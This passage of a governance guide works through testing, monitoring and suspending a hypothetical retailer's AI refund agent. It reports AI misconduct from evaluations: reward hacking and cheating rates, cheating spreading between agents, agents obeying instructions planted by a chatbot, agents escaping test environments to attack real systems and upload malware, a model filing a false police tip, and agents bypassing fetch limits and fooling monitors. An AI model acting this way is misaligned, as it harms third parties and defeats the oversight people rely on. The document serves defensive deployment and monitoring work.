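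The testers also set up a scenario in which a malicious chatbot planted instructions in its replies. The agent sometimes followed these instructions and visited arbitrary web addresses. IMDA doesn't say how often this happened, so its account is more useful for deciding what to test than for measuring risk.

Realistic details matter because an agent may behave differently if the test looks artificial. In earlier work, the Singapore and Korean institutes noticed that agents tended to assume a scenario was synthetic when it contained addresses such as bob@example.com. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

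But the more a test resembles the real world, the more harm an agent can do if it gets out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. The retailer's test system should have believable customers and a payment service that behaves like the real one, but no connection to a bank, to live email or to real customers' data.

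### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the task was meant to achieve, which researchers call reward hacking. If the retailer scored its agent on how many requests it closed, the agent might close some without paying the refund.

UK AISI, a government body that tests AI models, reports cheating in every capability evaluation it ran, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% of 475 runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most models didn't admit it when asked afterwards. NIST describes agents that solved a task with information they would not have in real use. The retailer should therefore read a sample of the runs its agent passed as well as those it failed.

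Reading may not be enough, because both people and AI judges can miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The retailer could do the same by setting up a test refund that the agent can mark as paid without paying it, then comparing the order and payment records.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, compares 20 models across 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each one cheated. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The figures below come from the tracker and from Faisal's account of it.

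| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A deployer can use these figures to draw up a shortlist. A model that cheats in half its runs is a poor choice for unsupervised work, whatever it costs. The developer's name is an unreliable guide, since two Google models in the table have rates of 8.0% and 62.8%. If a supplier replaces the model inside an agent, the deployer should test the agent again, even if the new model comes from the same developer.

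The small differences near the top are less reliable. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The retailer also shouldn't expect 160 cheats a month (0.8% of 20,000 requests), because Gray Swan's scenarios are not a sample of refund requests. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also makes it hard for a deployer to judge how closely the items resemble its own work.

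A low cheating rate is also a poor guide to a model's other weaknesses. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to instructions hidden in outside content, so a retailer that chose a model by cheating rate alone might pick one that attackers can hijack more easily. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Testing agents one at a time can also miss cheating that spreads between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When a cheat was recorded as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

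A company running several agents with a shared memory should test them together, with the memory switched on. If one agent cheats, the company should remove that work from the shared memory rather than just mark it as rejected, and keep a copy in the audit trail.

### What a clean test can prove

Even if the refund agent completes 3,000 varied test requests without a serious error, it could cause 20 serious errors a month after launch.

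If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a serious error, the limit is about one in 1,000, or 20 serious errors in a month of 20,000 requests.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the rate | Serious errors a month at that rate | Monthly cost at that rate |
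|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 200 | $20,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | $2,000,000 |
| 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.5 | $50,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.1 | $10,000 |

The true rate may be far below the upper limit. But to show that the rate is below the retailer's guess of one in 200,000, the agent would have to complete about 600,000 runs, or 30 months of real requests, without a serious error. A single serious error would raise the number of runs needed to about 950,000.

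The retailer could simulate 600,000 requests much faster, but the formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real requests. Running 100 test cases 6,000 times each mainly shows how the agent handles those 100 cases. A model playing the customer can add variety, though Singapore AISI found that its simulated users sometimes invented details and misled the agent. A run with no reported leak also counts as clean only if the retailer's checks would have detected one.

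It is better to concentrate testing on the cases where a serious error is most likely. Suppose the agent can confuse two customers only if they share a name, and this applies to 1% of requests. To keep the overall rate below one in 200,000, the agent must make fewer than one serious error in 2,000 of these requests. Showing this would take about 6,000 runs without a serious error. The smaller number of runs is enough only if the retailer is right about where the danger lies. If the agent also confuses customers who live at the same address, the 6,000 runs will not reveal those errors.

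If ordinary software sends the fixed email instead, the retailer can test that software directly and no longer needs 600,000 clean runs to trust the emails.

### The evidence file and its auditors

The retailer should keep an evidence file detailed enough for someone outside the project to repeat the tests. For the refund agent, the file would list the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools; every test case and its result; and each failure the team accepted, with the reason.

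In *CAGE-1*, a framework for deciding whether agents are ready to deploy, Sure (2026) also asks for proof that each control works before an action takes effect. Logs show what happened, but they don't prove that a control would have stopped a bad action in time. In one of Sure's examples, a finance agent is allowed to prepare a $75,000 payment, but the system must hold it until the required approval arrives. The file should therefore include a test showing that the system holds the payment when nobody approves it.

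CAGE-1 scores an agent on 12 dimensions, including authority, tool safety and behaviour after a failure. The possible outcomes are to approve, restrict, fix, reject or keep monitoring the agent. CAGE-1 is one person's proposal and not a recognised standard, but it sensibly points out that a useful agent can still be unfit to launch if the controls on its riskiest actions are weak.

Internal auditors know the company and can see its data, but they may report to the executive who wants to launch. Outside auditors don't report to that executive, but the company chooses them, pays them and usually decides what they examine. Even in a careful outside test, the tester can also be involved in fixing the problems. Knovel's 240 hours at City Developments included remediation, so in the second round it may partly have been checking its own work.

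Certificates cover less than buyers often assume. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and internal audits. A certification body checks whether the organisation's management system meets these requirements within a stated scope. It doesn't certify individual agents or measure their error rates, so a supplier with a valid certificate could still sell an agent that leaks customer data. A buyer should read the scope first, because it may not include the product on offer.

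AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is a standard for AI agents. Certification involves technical tests of the agent and a review of the company's controls, so a buyer should learn more about a particular product from it than from ISO/IEC 42001 certification. AIUC-1 certification can't cover the tools and data that the buyer connects later. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which developed the standard, also offers insurance for agents. It could lose money when certified agents fail, which gives it a reason to be strict, but it also gains when more companies seek certification.

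Before relying on any audit, the retailer should ask who paid for it, who chose the tests and which version of the agent the auditor examined. It should also ask to see which tests the agent failed, because it can't check the auditor's judgement from a certificate alone.

### Who signs

PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports among four groups. IMDA describes the arrangement, and a retailer could adapt it as follows:

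| Role at PwC Singapore | Responsibility | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirms the business need and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight | Head of customer service |
| Technology risk management team | Helps assess the risks and advises on controls | Security and risk staff |
| AI Factory, the development team | Designs, builds and monitors the agent, and manages changes to it | Engineers who build the refund agent |
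| End users and subject specialists | Check and approve drafts before anyone relies on them | Refund clerks |

IMDA's account doesn't name the person who approves the launch. The use case owner, here the head of customer service, is the natural candidate because she is accountable for how the company uses the agent. But she also benefits most from the $60,000 monthly saving, and she may not have the authority to accept a $100,000 loss. An executive with that authority should sign as well.

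The engineers should supply the evidence but not approve their own work. The risk staff should give a written opinion, and the two signatories should record their reasons if they overrule it. Everyone should agree on the passing scores before the tests begin, because a team that has already announced a launch date can easily explain away a bad result.

### Staged rollout at GovTech

A company can limit the harm from problems its tests missed by launching in stages. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, introduced coding agents this way, starting with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and adding Claude Code in April 2026.

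In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. This limited what the agents could do while GovTech set up central logging and tested a safer way to connect approved tools.

The second phase was beginning when IMDA published its account in May 2026. GovTech planned to extend access first to developers in other government agencies, then to outside contractors. It also planned to introduce tools one at a time, starting with the design program Figma.

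In response to the first phase, GovTech let users run some commands in an isolated environment without asking for approval each time, which reduced the burden on reviewers. It also dropped a complicated local set-up that had discouraged developers from using the approved connections. IMDA doesn't report how many errors the agents made or what result would have delayed the second phase. A company copying the approach should set that threshold before it starts.

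The retailer might begin with 5% of its requests, or 1,000 a month, all from logged-in customers. At the expected rates, it would see about ten ordinary errors and almost certainly no serious ones. The first month couldn't confirm that serious errors occur only once in 200,000 requests, but it could expose a much worse fault. If the agent leaked data once in every 1,000 requests, the retailer would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one leak that month. The expected cost of the leaks would be $100,000, compared with $2 million a month after a full launch.

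### Conditions for launch

Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026) proposes seven questions to answer before deployment, on matters such as ownership, access and logging. The last is how much damage the agent could do if an attacker took control of it today, and whether the company could accept that. The paper also suggests that executives ask whether staff can trace everything an agent did in the past 24 hours and revoke its access within minutes.

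The only reliable way to find out how quickly staff can stop the agent is to try it. Someone on the customer-service shift, rather than the engineer who built the agent, should suspend it in the test environment while it is handling requests. A colleague should time how long it takes until no more tool calls get through. At 28 requests an hour, a ten-minute delay lets through about five requests, while a two-hour search for the right password lets through 56. The team should then find any half-finished refunds and hand the waiting customers to staff.

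If the retailer can't meet one of the conditions below, it should postpone the launch or remove the actions that depend on that condition.

| Condition | What the signatories should see |
|---|---|
| **Owner** | A named owner in the register, and a deputy who can be reached at weekends |
| **Legal duties** | A written check of the laws that apply, and a contract that gives the retailer access to logs and notice of model changes |
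| **Permissions** | A list of the agent's tools, with a reason for each and an expiry date for its access |
| **Limits** | A test showing that the enforcement point blocked every forbidden action |
| **Human approval** | The share of planted errors that the refund clerks caught |
| **Workflow tests** | Repeated runs of the exact version due to launch, with all failures listed |
| **Attack tests** | Attempts to obtain another customer's data or redirect a refund, including some after a long, friendly conversation |
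| **Residual risk** | The expected loss, the worst plausible loss and the number of clean runs behind the estimate |
| **Monitoring** | Alarm limits for the live agent, and a person who will respond to them |
| **Rehearsed rollback** | The date and timing of a successful suspension, a tested return to the earlier version, and staff who can take over the requests |
| **First stage** | The number of requests, the results needed to expand and the results that would stop the rollout |
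| **Approval** | The signatures of the owner and the executive who accepts the residual risk, with the risk staff's opinion attached |

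## Monitoring the live agent and setting alarm thresholds

The retailer's tests used requests that its own staff wrote or chose. After launch, customers will send requests no tester thought of, and the supplier may change the model. The retailer will learn of the resulting errors only if it records what the agent does and checks the records for them.

### What to record

The log should let an investigator follow one refund from the customer's message to the money. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this chain "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data to the action's effect, with a separate entry each time one agent hands work to another. IMDA recommends monitoring several layers, so that a company can tell where a failure began. For the cracked kettle, the log might contain this:

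| Layer | What to record | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **User request** | The message, the time and the customer's account | The message contained planted instructions |
| **Model step** | The versions of the model and instructions, everything the model received, and its output | The model received a note about another customer |
| **Tool call** | The tool, the values passed to it, the credential, the rule the enforcement point applied and any approver | The model asked for a refund on the wrong order |
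| **Effect** | The payment service's own record, the order record before and after, and the email as sent | The payment failed, but the agent told the customer it had gone through |

The four entries need a shared reference number because the refund agent makes 80,000 tool calls a month, at about four per request, and matching them to customers by time of day would be impractical. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software activity that IMDA mentions, provides such a number.

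IMDA suggests prioritizing high-risk activities, such as payments and changes to records. The retailer should also log every order lookup, even though lookups don't change records, because a data leak often starts with opening the wrong customer's order.

### Protecting the log and the people in it

An audit trail is useful only if nobody can alter it without being detected. IMDA asks companies to make sure that nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures, but doesn't say how. A common method is to store in each log entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one character changes the hash. If someone later changes a $500 refund to $50, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

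An intruder who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. The retailer should therefore copy the latest fingerprint every hour to a separate system with a different administrator. The fingerprints don't show whether an entry was true when it was written, so the enforcement point and the payment service should write the entries, and the agent should have no access to the log.

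The log will also hold customers' names, addresses and complaints. The GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it, and often gives customers a right to have it deleted. These rules conflict with keeping a log that nobody can alter. One solution is to store the personal details outside the log, encrypted with a different key for each customer. The log then holds only an order number and a fingerprint of the encrypted text. When the retailer deletes a customer's key, the details become unreadable and the chain of fingerprints stays intact.

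Someone could still use the order number to identify the customer, so the rest of the log needs restricted access and a deletion date too. Deleting it after thirty days would be too soon, because some customers won't notice a missing refund until their next card statement. The retailer may also have to keep some records longer as evidence for a legal claim.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

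ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model made it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

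The harm was small because the site's records had the tip marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic was lucky, since the spam marking was not one of its own controls. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

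Anthropic could still trace the submission ten weeks later, so it evidently had a record of it but no alarm that caught it. A simple rule that flagged every form sent to an outside website could have alerted someone that night. Before it found the tip, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

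The refund agent handles about 48,000 requests in 72 days. If a faulty update raised its rate of serious errors to one in 20,000, the retailer could expect two or three data leaks in that time, which together would cost $240,000 on average. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline would start only when the retailer noticed a leak.

### Three kinds of alarm

The simplest alarm is a fixed limit. IMDA's examples are attempted unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls within a set time. Fixed limits are easy to run and predictable, but they catch only problems that someone thought to measure. A limit on refunds paid won't reveal that the agent has started refusing valid claims, so the retailer should also set a limit on the share of requests the agent refuses. An agent may also get around a limit. In some of the cases Anthropic reported in October, Claude used link-shortening services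 to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Software can also learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything unusual, such as a sudden run of refunds for one product. This can reveal problems nobody predicted. However, the software treats a fault that was there from the first day as normal, and it may do the same with a fault that grows slowly. It may also flag harmless changes, such as a Christmas rush. Rare errors get lost among these harmless flags. If the software flags 1% of requests, staff get 200 flags a month, or about 2,000 for each serious error. Even if the software catches every serious error, a reviewer who has dismissed that many harmless flags might well dismiss a real one too.

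A second model can judge things that are hard to count, such as whether a reply makes sense, but the agent it monitors can mislead it. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

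Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that can block an action while the model is running caught this behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Hiding the agent's explanations from the monitor might not be enough. Claude Code's automatic reviewer works that way and would have blocked only two of the three incidents.

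A monitor also can't find incidents in records it never receives. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. One of the missed transcripts contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and became known only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The retailer could use the same two stages on a small scale. Ordinary software would pick out every request in which a name, address or card doesn't match the order, and a model would read only those.

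### What a weekly sample can detect

The retailer also needs people to check a random sample of requests, because none of these alarms measures how often the agent is wrong. Suppose auditors check 500 of the roughly 4,600 requests the agent handles each week. At an error rate of 1%, they should find about five errors, though chance might produce three one week and eight the next. The alarm threshold has to be above this normal variation but still low enough to catch a real rise in the error rate.

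If errors are independent, the chance of finding exactly k in a week is close to e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / k!, the Poisson formula for an average of five. The chance of 12 or more is about 0.0055, so an alarm set at 12 would go off by chance roughly one week in 180. If the error rate rises to 3%, the average becomes 15, and the alarm would detect the rise in the first week about 80% of the time.

| Errors that trigger the alarm | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Chance of catching a rise to 2% in the first week | Chance of catching a rise to 3% in the first week |
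|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 week in 7 or 8 | 78% | 98% |
| 10 | 1 week in 31 | 54% | 93% |
| 12 | 1 week in 180 | 30% | 82% |
| 15 | 1 week in 4,400 | 8% | 53% |

An alarm at 8 would go off falsely about seven times a year, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously. An alarm at 12 is a reasonable compromise, but it is slow to catch a doubling of the error rate. Adding up four weeks at a time helps, because the expected total is 20 and an alarm at 33 would catch a doubling nearly 90% of the time once all four weeks were affected. The chance of a false alarm in any one four-week total would be about as low as in any one week with the alarm at 12.

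These figures hold only if the auditors notice every error. If they miss half, they will find two or three in a normal week and seven or eight after the rate triples. An alarm set at 12 would then have only an 8% chance of catching the rise in the first week. The retailer should first measure what its auditors catch, using planted errors like those it uses for its refund clerks, and set the alarm accordingly. If the auditors do miss half, an alarm set at 8 would catch the tripling in nearly half of weeks and still rarely go off when the error rate is normal.

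Each check takes three minutes and costs $3, so the weekly sample costs about $6,500 a month. A rise from 1% to 3% costs the retailer an extra $20,000 a month, so the sample is good value when a rise is likely, as it is just after launch or a major change. In quieter periods, 400 checks a month may be enough.

### Why one serious error is enough

The weekly sample will almost never include a serious error. At one serious error per 200,000 requests, a sample of 500 has a 0.25% chance of containing one. On average, the auditors would see one every 400 weeks, or nearly eight years.

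Suppose the rate of serious errors rises tenfold, to one in 20,000. The agent now loses the retailer $50,000 a month, but a serious error will appear in the sample only once every 40 weeks on average. By then, the retailer will have lost about $460,000. Even when the auditors find one, it raises that week's count from about five to six, far below the alarm threshold of 12.

A single confirmed leak must therefore trigger a response, however good the other figures look, because it may be the first of many. It doesn't prove that the agent has got worse, since even at the retailer's guessed rate there is about a 10% chance of at least one leak in any month. Pausing the agent for a day gives up about $2,000 in savings, and another leak costs $100,000, so pausing is worthwhile if the chance of another leak that day is above 2%.

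To notice a single leak, the retailer has to run its automatic check for other customers' details on every outgoing message. If a customer writes to say they have received somebody else's details, that message should reach the agent's owner the same day and not wait in the queue that the agent answers.

The retailer can also learn from near misses, when the enforcement point stops the agent from opening another customer's order. These blocked attempts should be much more common than leaks, so a change in their number shows up sooner. If they rise from 20 a week to 60, staff should investigate even though no data has leaked.

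### Choosing the response in advance

The retailer should decide in advance what each alarm will trigger, because the employee on duty at night may not know how serious it is. IMDA recommends matching the response to the risk. Staff can review a minor alarm at a scheduled time, while a more serious one might halt the agent until a person has assessed it. For a catastrophic malfunction, IMDA suggests shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

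A circuit breaker halts the agent without waiting for a person. Anthropic now has one for its cybersecurity tests. When a classifier detects a model trying to break out of its test environment, the breaker blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The retailer could build its breaker into the enforcement point, which would block all further calls until a named person switched the agent back on.

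| What the retailer measures | Level that triggers the alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the weekly sample of 500 | 8 to 11 | **Review later:** the owner reads the cases within two working days |
| Share of requests refused | Twice the usual level over a day | **Review later:** a clerk checks 50 refusals the next morning |
| Errors in the weekly sample of 500 | 12 or more | **Pause for a person:** the agent holds all new refunds until the owner has read the cases |
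| Calls blocked in one conversation | 2 | **Pause for a person:** a clerk takes over the conversation |
| Refunds paid in any hour | More than $7,000 | **Circuit breaker** |
| Payments with no matching log entry | 1 | **Circuit breaker** |
| Messages containing another customer's data | 1 | **Circuit breaker** |

The hourly limit is five times what the agent would pay in an average hour if it granted every request. If a loop made it pay ten times the usual amount, the breaker would stop it in half an hour, while the $40,000 daily cap would take about three hours.

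Blocked calls have an alarm because agents often respond to a block by looking for a way around it. Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its October report involved Claude working around a restriction "instead of stopping". A second blocked call in the same conversation may mean the refund agent is doing the same.

The retailer can use sensitive breakers because an unnecessary one-hour halt costs it only about $84 in savings. A hospital whose agent orders medicines would have to weigh false alarms much more carefully.

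People can also wrongly dismiss a good alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes done this with automated warnings about flawed training environments, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The retailer could require a written reason and a second person's agreement before anyone closes a serious alarm. Returning the agent to full service is a separate decision.

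Telukunta and colleagues propose a more gradual response based on an "error budget", the number of errors a company will tolerate in a given period. As the agent uses up its budget, it loses autonomy. If the refund agent had a budget of 250 ordinary errors a month and the audits suggested that it had made 200 by the middle of the month, the retailer could lower the amount the agent may refund without approval instead of shutting it down. This wouldn't work for data leaks, because a company shouldn't tolerate any.

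### When a change makes old tests unreliable

A new model, tool or use can immediately make both alarm thresholds and test results unreliable. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a review, and gives four types.

| Type of trigger | IMDA's examples | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Model updates, changes to tools | The supplier replaces the model, or the agent can now issue vouchers |
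| **Environmental** | A new domain or business context | The retailer starts selling other companies' goods |
| **Performance** | Unusual behaviour, declining results | The weekly sample contains 12 errors |
| **Regulatory** | New compliance requirements | A new law changes customers' refund rights |

The retailer should add incidents at other companies to the list. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that one of Anthropic's incidents had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If another company's agent leaks data, the retailer can quickly search its own logs for the same fault and may find a leak that no alarm caught.

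IMDA would match the depth of review to the risk of the change. A small change to the instructions might need only a light check, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full review. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions might require an immediate new risk assessment. But even a short edit, such as adding "be generous to loyal customers" to the refund agent's instructions, could change thousands of payments. The retailer should judge each change by the actions it could affect and rerun the automated tests after every edit.

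In *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026), seven technology leaders discuss their AI challenges for 2027, including changing models and agents' permissions. Their advice to retest is sound, because even a small change in version number can bring a large change in behaviour. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1. That update was an improvement, but a deployer can't assume that the next one will be, or that a model which does better on one test will also handle refunds better.

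A supplier may also change a model without changing its name, so recording the version in the log isn't enough. The retailer could run the same 50 requests in its test environment every night and investigate any sudden change in the results. When the retailer knows in advance about a new model, it can first run the model on copies of real requests, without letting it pay anyone, and have staff review the cases where the old and new models disagree. The new model can then start with 5% of requests, as the agent did at launch.

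The alarm threshold needs resetting even when the agent improves. If a better model halves the error rate to 0.5%, the weekly sample should contain only two or three errors. The retailer should then lower the threshold from 12 to 8, because an alarm set at 12 would miss a later rise to 2%, four times the new normal rate, in about 70% of weeks.

Reviews can also fall behind when changes come too quickly. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks. The retailer could freeze changes to its agent from mid-November until Christmas returns are over, except for urgent fixes.

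## Deciding whether to restrict, suspend or retire an agent

A circuit breaker can halt the refund agent within a second, but a person then has to decide whether to bring it back and in what form. One bad event is weak evidence that an agent has got worse, but waiting for stronger evidence can cost the retailer $100,000 for each further bad event.

### From blocking one customer to retiring the agent

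The idea of graded responses comes from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for AI developers that sets out twenty ways to limit a model after its release. The mildest measures block individual users or cap how often people can use the model. Stronger ones remove features or forbid certain uses, and the strongest shut the model down. The report focused on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, and adapted its procedures from cybersecurity. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later described the same measures as a spectrum of options that developers can combine.

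Only two of the twenty measures limit a model's autonomy or its use of tools. Those two are the most useful to a company that deploys an agent, because it controls the agent's tools and permissions but usually can't retrain the model. The retailer's own list might look like this:

| Response | What it costs | Who may order it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand one conversation to a clerk** | The $3 saving on that request | The enforcement point or any clerk | Seconds |
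| **Cap the number of refunds per hour** | Longer waits at busy times | The shift supervisor | Minutes |
| **Require approval for more refunds** | $3 for each extra review | The shift supervisor | Minutes |
| **Remove a tool or access to some data** | Part of the savings | The agent's owner or her deputy | The same day |
| **Return to an earlier version** | Whatever the update had improved | The owner or her deputy, with the engineer on call | The same day, if the supplier still offers that version |
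| **Suspend the agent** | About $2,000 a day in savings | A circuit breaker or anyone on the shift | Seconds |
| **Retire the agent** | All future savings, plus the cost of a replacement | The owner and the executive who accepted the risk at launch | Weeks |

### Who may stop the agent and who may restart it

Under these rules, a night-shift clerk can suspend the whole agent but can't remove individual tools. The rules are written this way because an hour's suspension costs $84 and is easy to reverse, whereas a hurried change to the permissions might leave the agent half working without anybody noticing. Retirement requires two signatures because it erases memory that staff may still need as evidence.

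For decades, factories have let workers stop production themselves. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it, and a similar system at Amazon, where customer-support staff can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. They also describe a hypothetical AI developer whose model starts hijacking other customers' requests overnight. The security team works out what is happening by 5 a.m., while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader checks the company's written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone, which she can do only because the plan already gives her that authority.

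Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials, the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators reviewed its advice. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this process can be cumbersome, since AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. A retailer could use a simpler process that requires the agent's owner and a member of the risk staff to agree before the agent returns, so that the person who benefits from the agent's savings doesn't decide alone.

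The plan also has to cover the case where nobody responds to an alert. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has new monitoring tools designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If staff can't resolve the alert within that time, the tools pause the activity automatically. The refund agent handles about 14 requests in half an hour, so the same rule would suit most of its alerts, but it would be far too slow for an agent that trades shares. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour.

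### One disclosure after a model update

Suppose the retailer lets its agent open any customer's order so it can help people who haven't logged in. The supplier then updates the model, and within the next 5,000 requests, about a week's work, the agent sends one customer's details to another. The circuit breaker halts the agent, and its owner has to decide what to do next.

Before counting the cost of serious errors, the agent earns the retailer $50,000 a month, or $2.50 per request. A serious error costs $100,000, so the agent breaks even at one serious error in 40,000 requests. One disclosure in 5,000 requests is eight times that rate, but it could be bad luck. If the true rate were one in 200,000, as the retailer originally guessed, the chance of at least one disclosure in 5,000 requests would be about 2.5%.

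To combine the old estimate with the new event, the owner can use a gamma distribution, a common choice that describes uncertainty about a rate with two numbers. The first (the "shape") works like a count of past errors, and the second like the total number of requests over which those errors were counted. She updates the estimate by adding the new errors to the first number and the new requests to the second.

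If the old record still counts after the update, she might start with 0.5 errors in 100,000 requests, which averages one in 200,000. Adding one error and 5,000 requests gives

(0.5 + 1) / (100,000 + 5,000) = 1 in 70,000.

If the update has mostly voided the old record, she should give it less weight. She could start with 0.05 errors in 10,000 requests, which has the same average but moves much further when new evidence arrives:

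(0.05 + 1) / (10,000 + 5,000) = about 1 in 14,000.

The first estimate is on the safe side of the break-even point and the second is well past it. If the retailer could only continue or suspend, the right choice would depend on how much the update had changed the model, which the retailer can't easily find out.

She has a third choice. She can give the agent a credential that opens only the orders of the customer who has logged in, and send everyone else to staff. In this example, that ends the disclosures and costs 30% of the $60,000 savings. The remaining $42,000, minus $10,000 for ordinary errors, leaves $32,000 a month. (The true figure would be slightly higher, because an agent that handles fewer requests also makes fewer ordinary errors.)

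| | Monthly result at 1 in 70,000 | Monthly result at 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue unchanged** | $21,000 | −$90,000 |
| **Suspend** | $0 | $0 |
| **Remove access to other customers' records** | $32,000 | $32,000 |

The restriction is the better choice on either estimate, so the owner doesn't have to settle which one is right. Continuing is better only if the rate is below one in 111,000. After this disclosure, the estimate would fall that low only if she gave the old record the weight of about 240,000 requests, a full year of service. She has little reason to give that much weight to a record from a different version of the model.

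The result depends more on how well the restriction works. If the restriction stopped fewer than about 77% of the disclosures, suspending the agent would be better under the second estimate. The retailer should therefore test the new credential by trying to open a stranger's order with it. Legal claims that made each disclosure more expensive would also lower the disclosure rate the retailer could tolerate.

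The retailer could also return to the earlier model. The agent should then be worth $40,000 a month if the update caused the disclosure, but only about $21,000 if the fault was already there, because going back wouldn't fix it. Going back is better than the restriction only if the retailer is at least 57% sure that the update caused the disclosure, and one disclosure that came a week after an update doesn't establish that.

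The agent should stay off while the engineers prepare the new credential. If the old record still counts after the update, suspending the agent gives up about $700 a day compared with letting it run. If the update has voided the record, running the agent loses about $3,000 a day. The owner would need to be more than 80% sure that the old record still counts to leave the agent on.

This arithmetic again treats disclosures as independent, which favours the agent. It also counts only the retailer's costs. The customer whose address went to a stranger also suffers a loss, and the retailer may not fully compensate her.

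### When to lift a restriction and when to retire the agent

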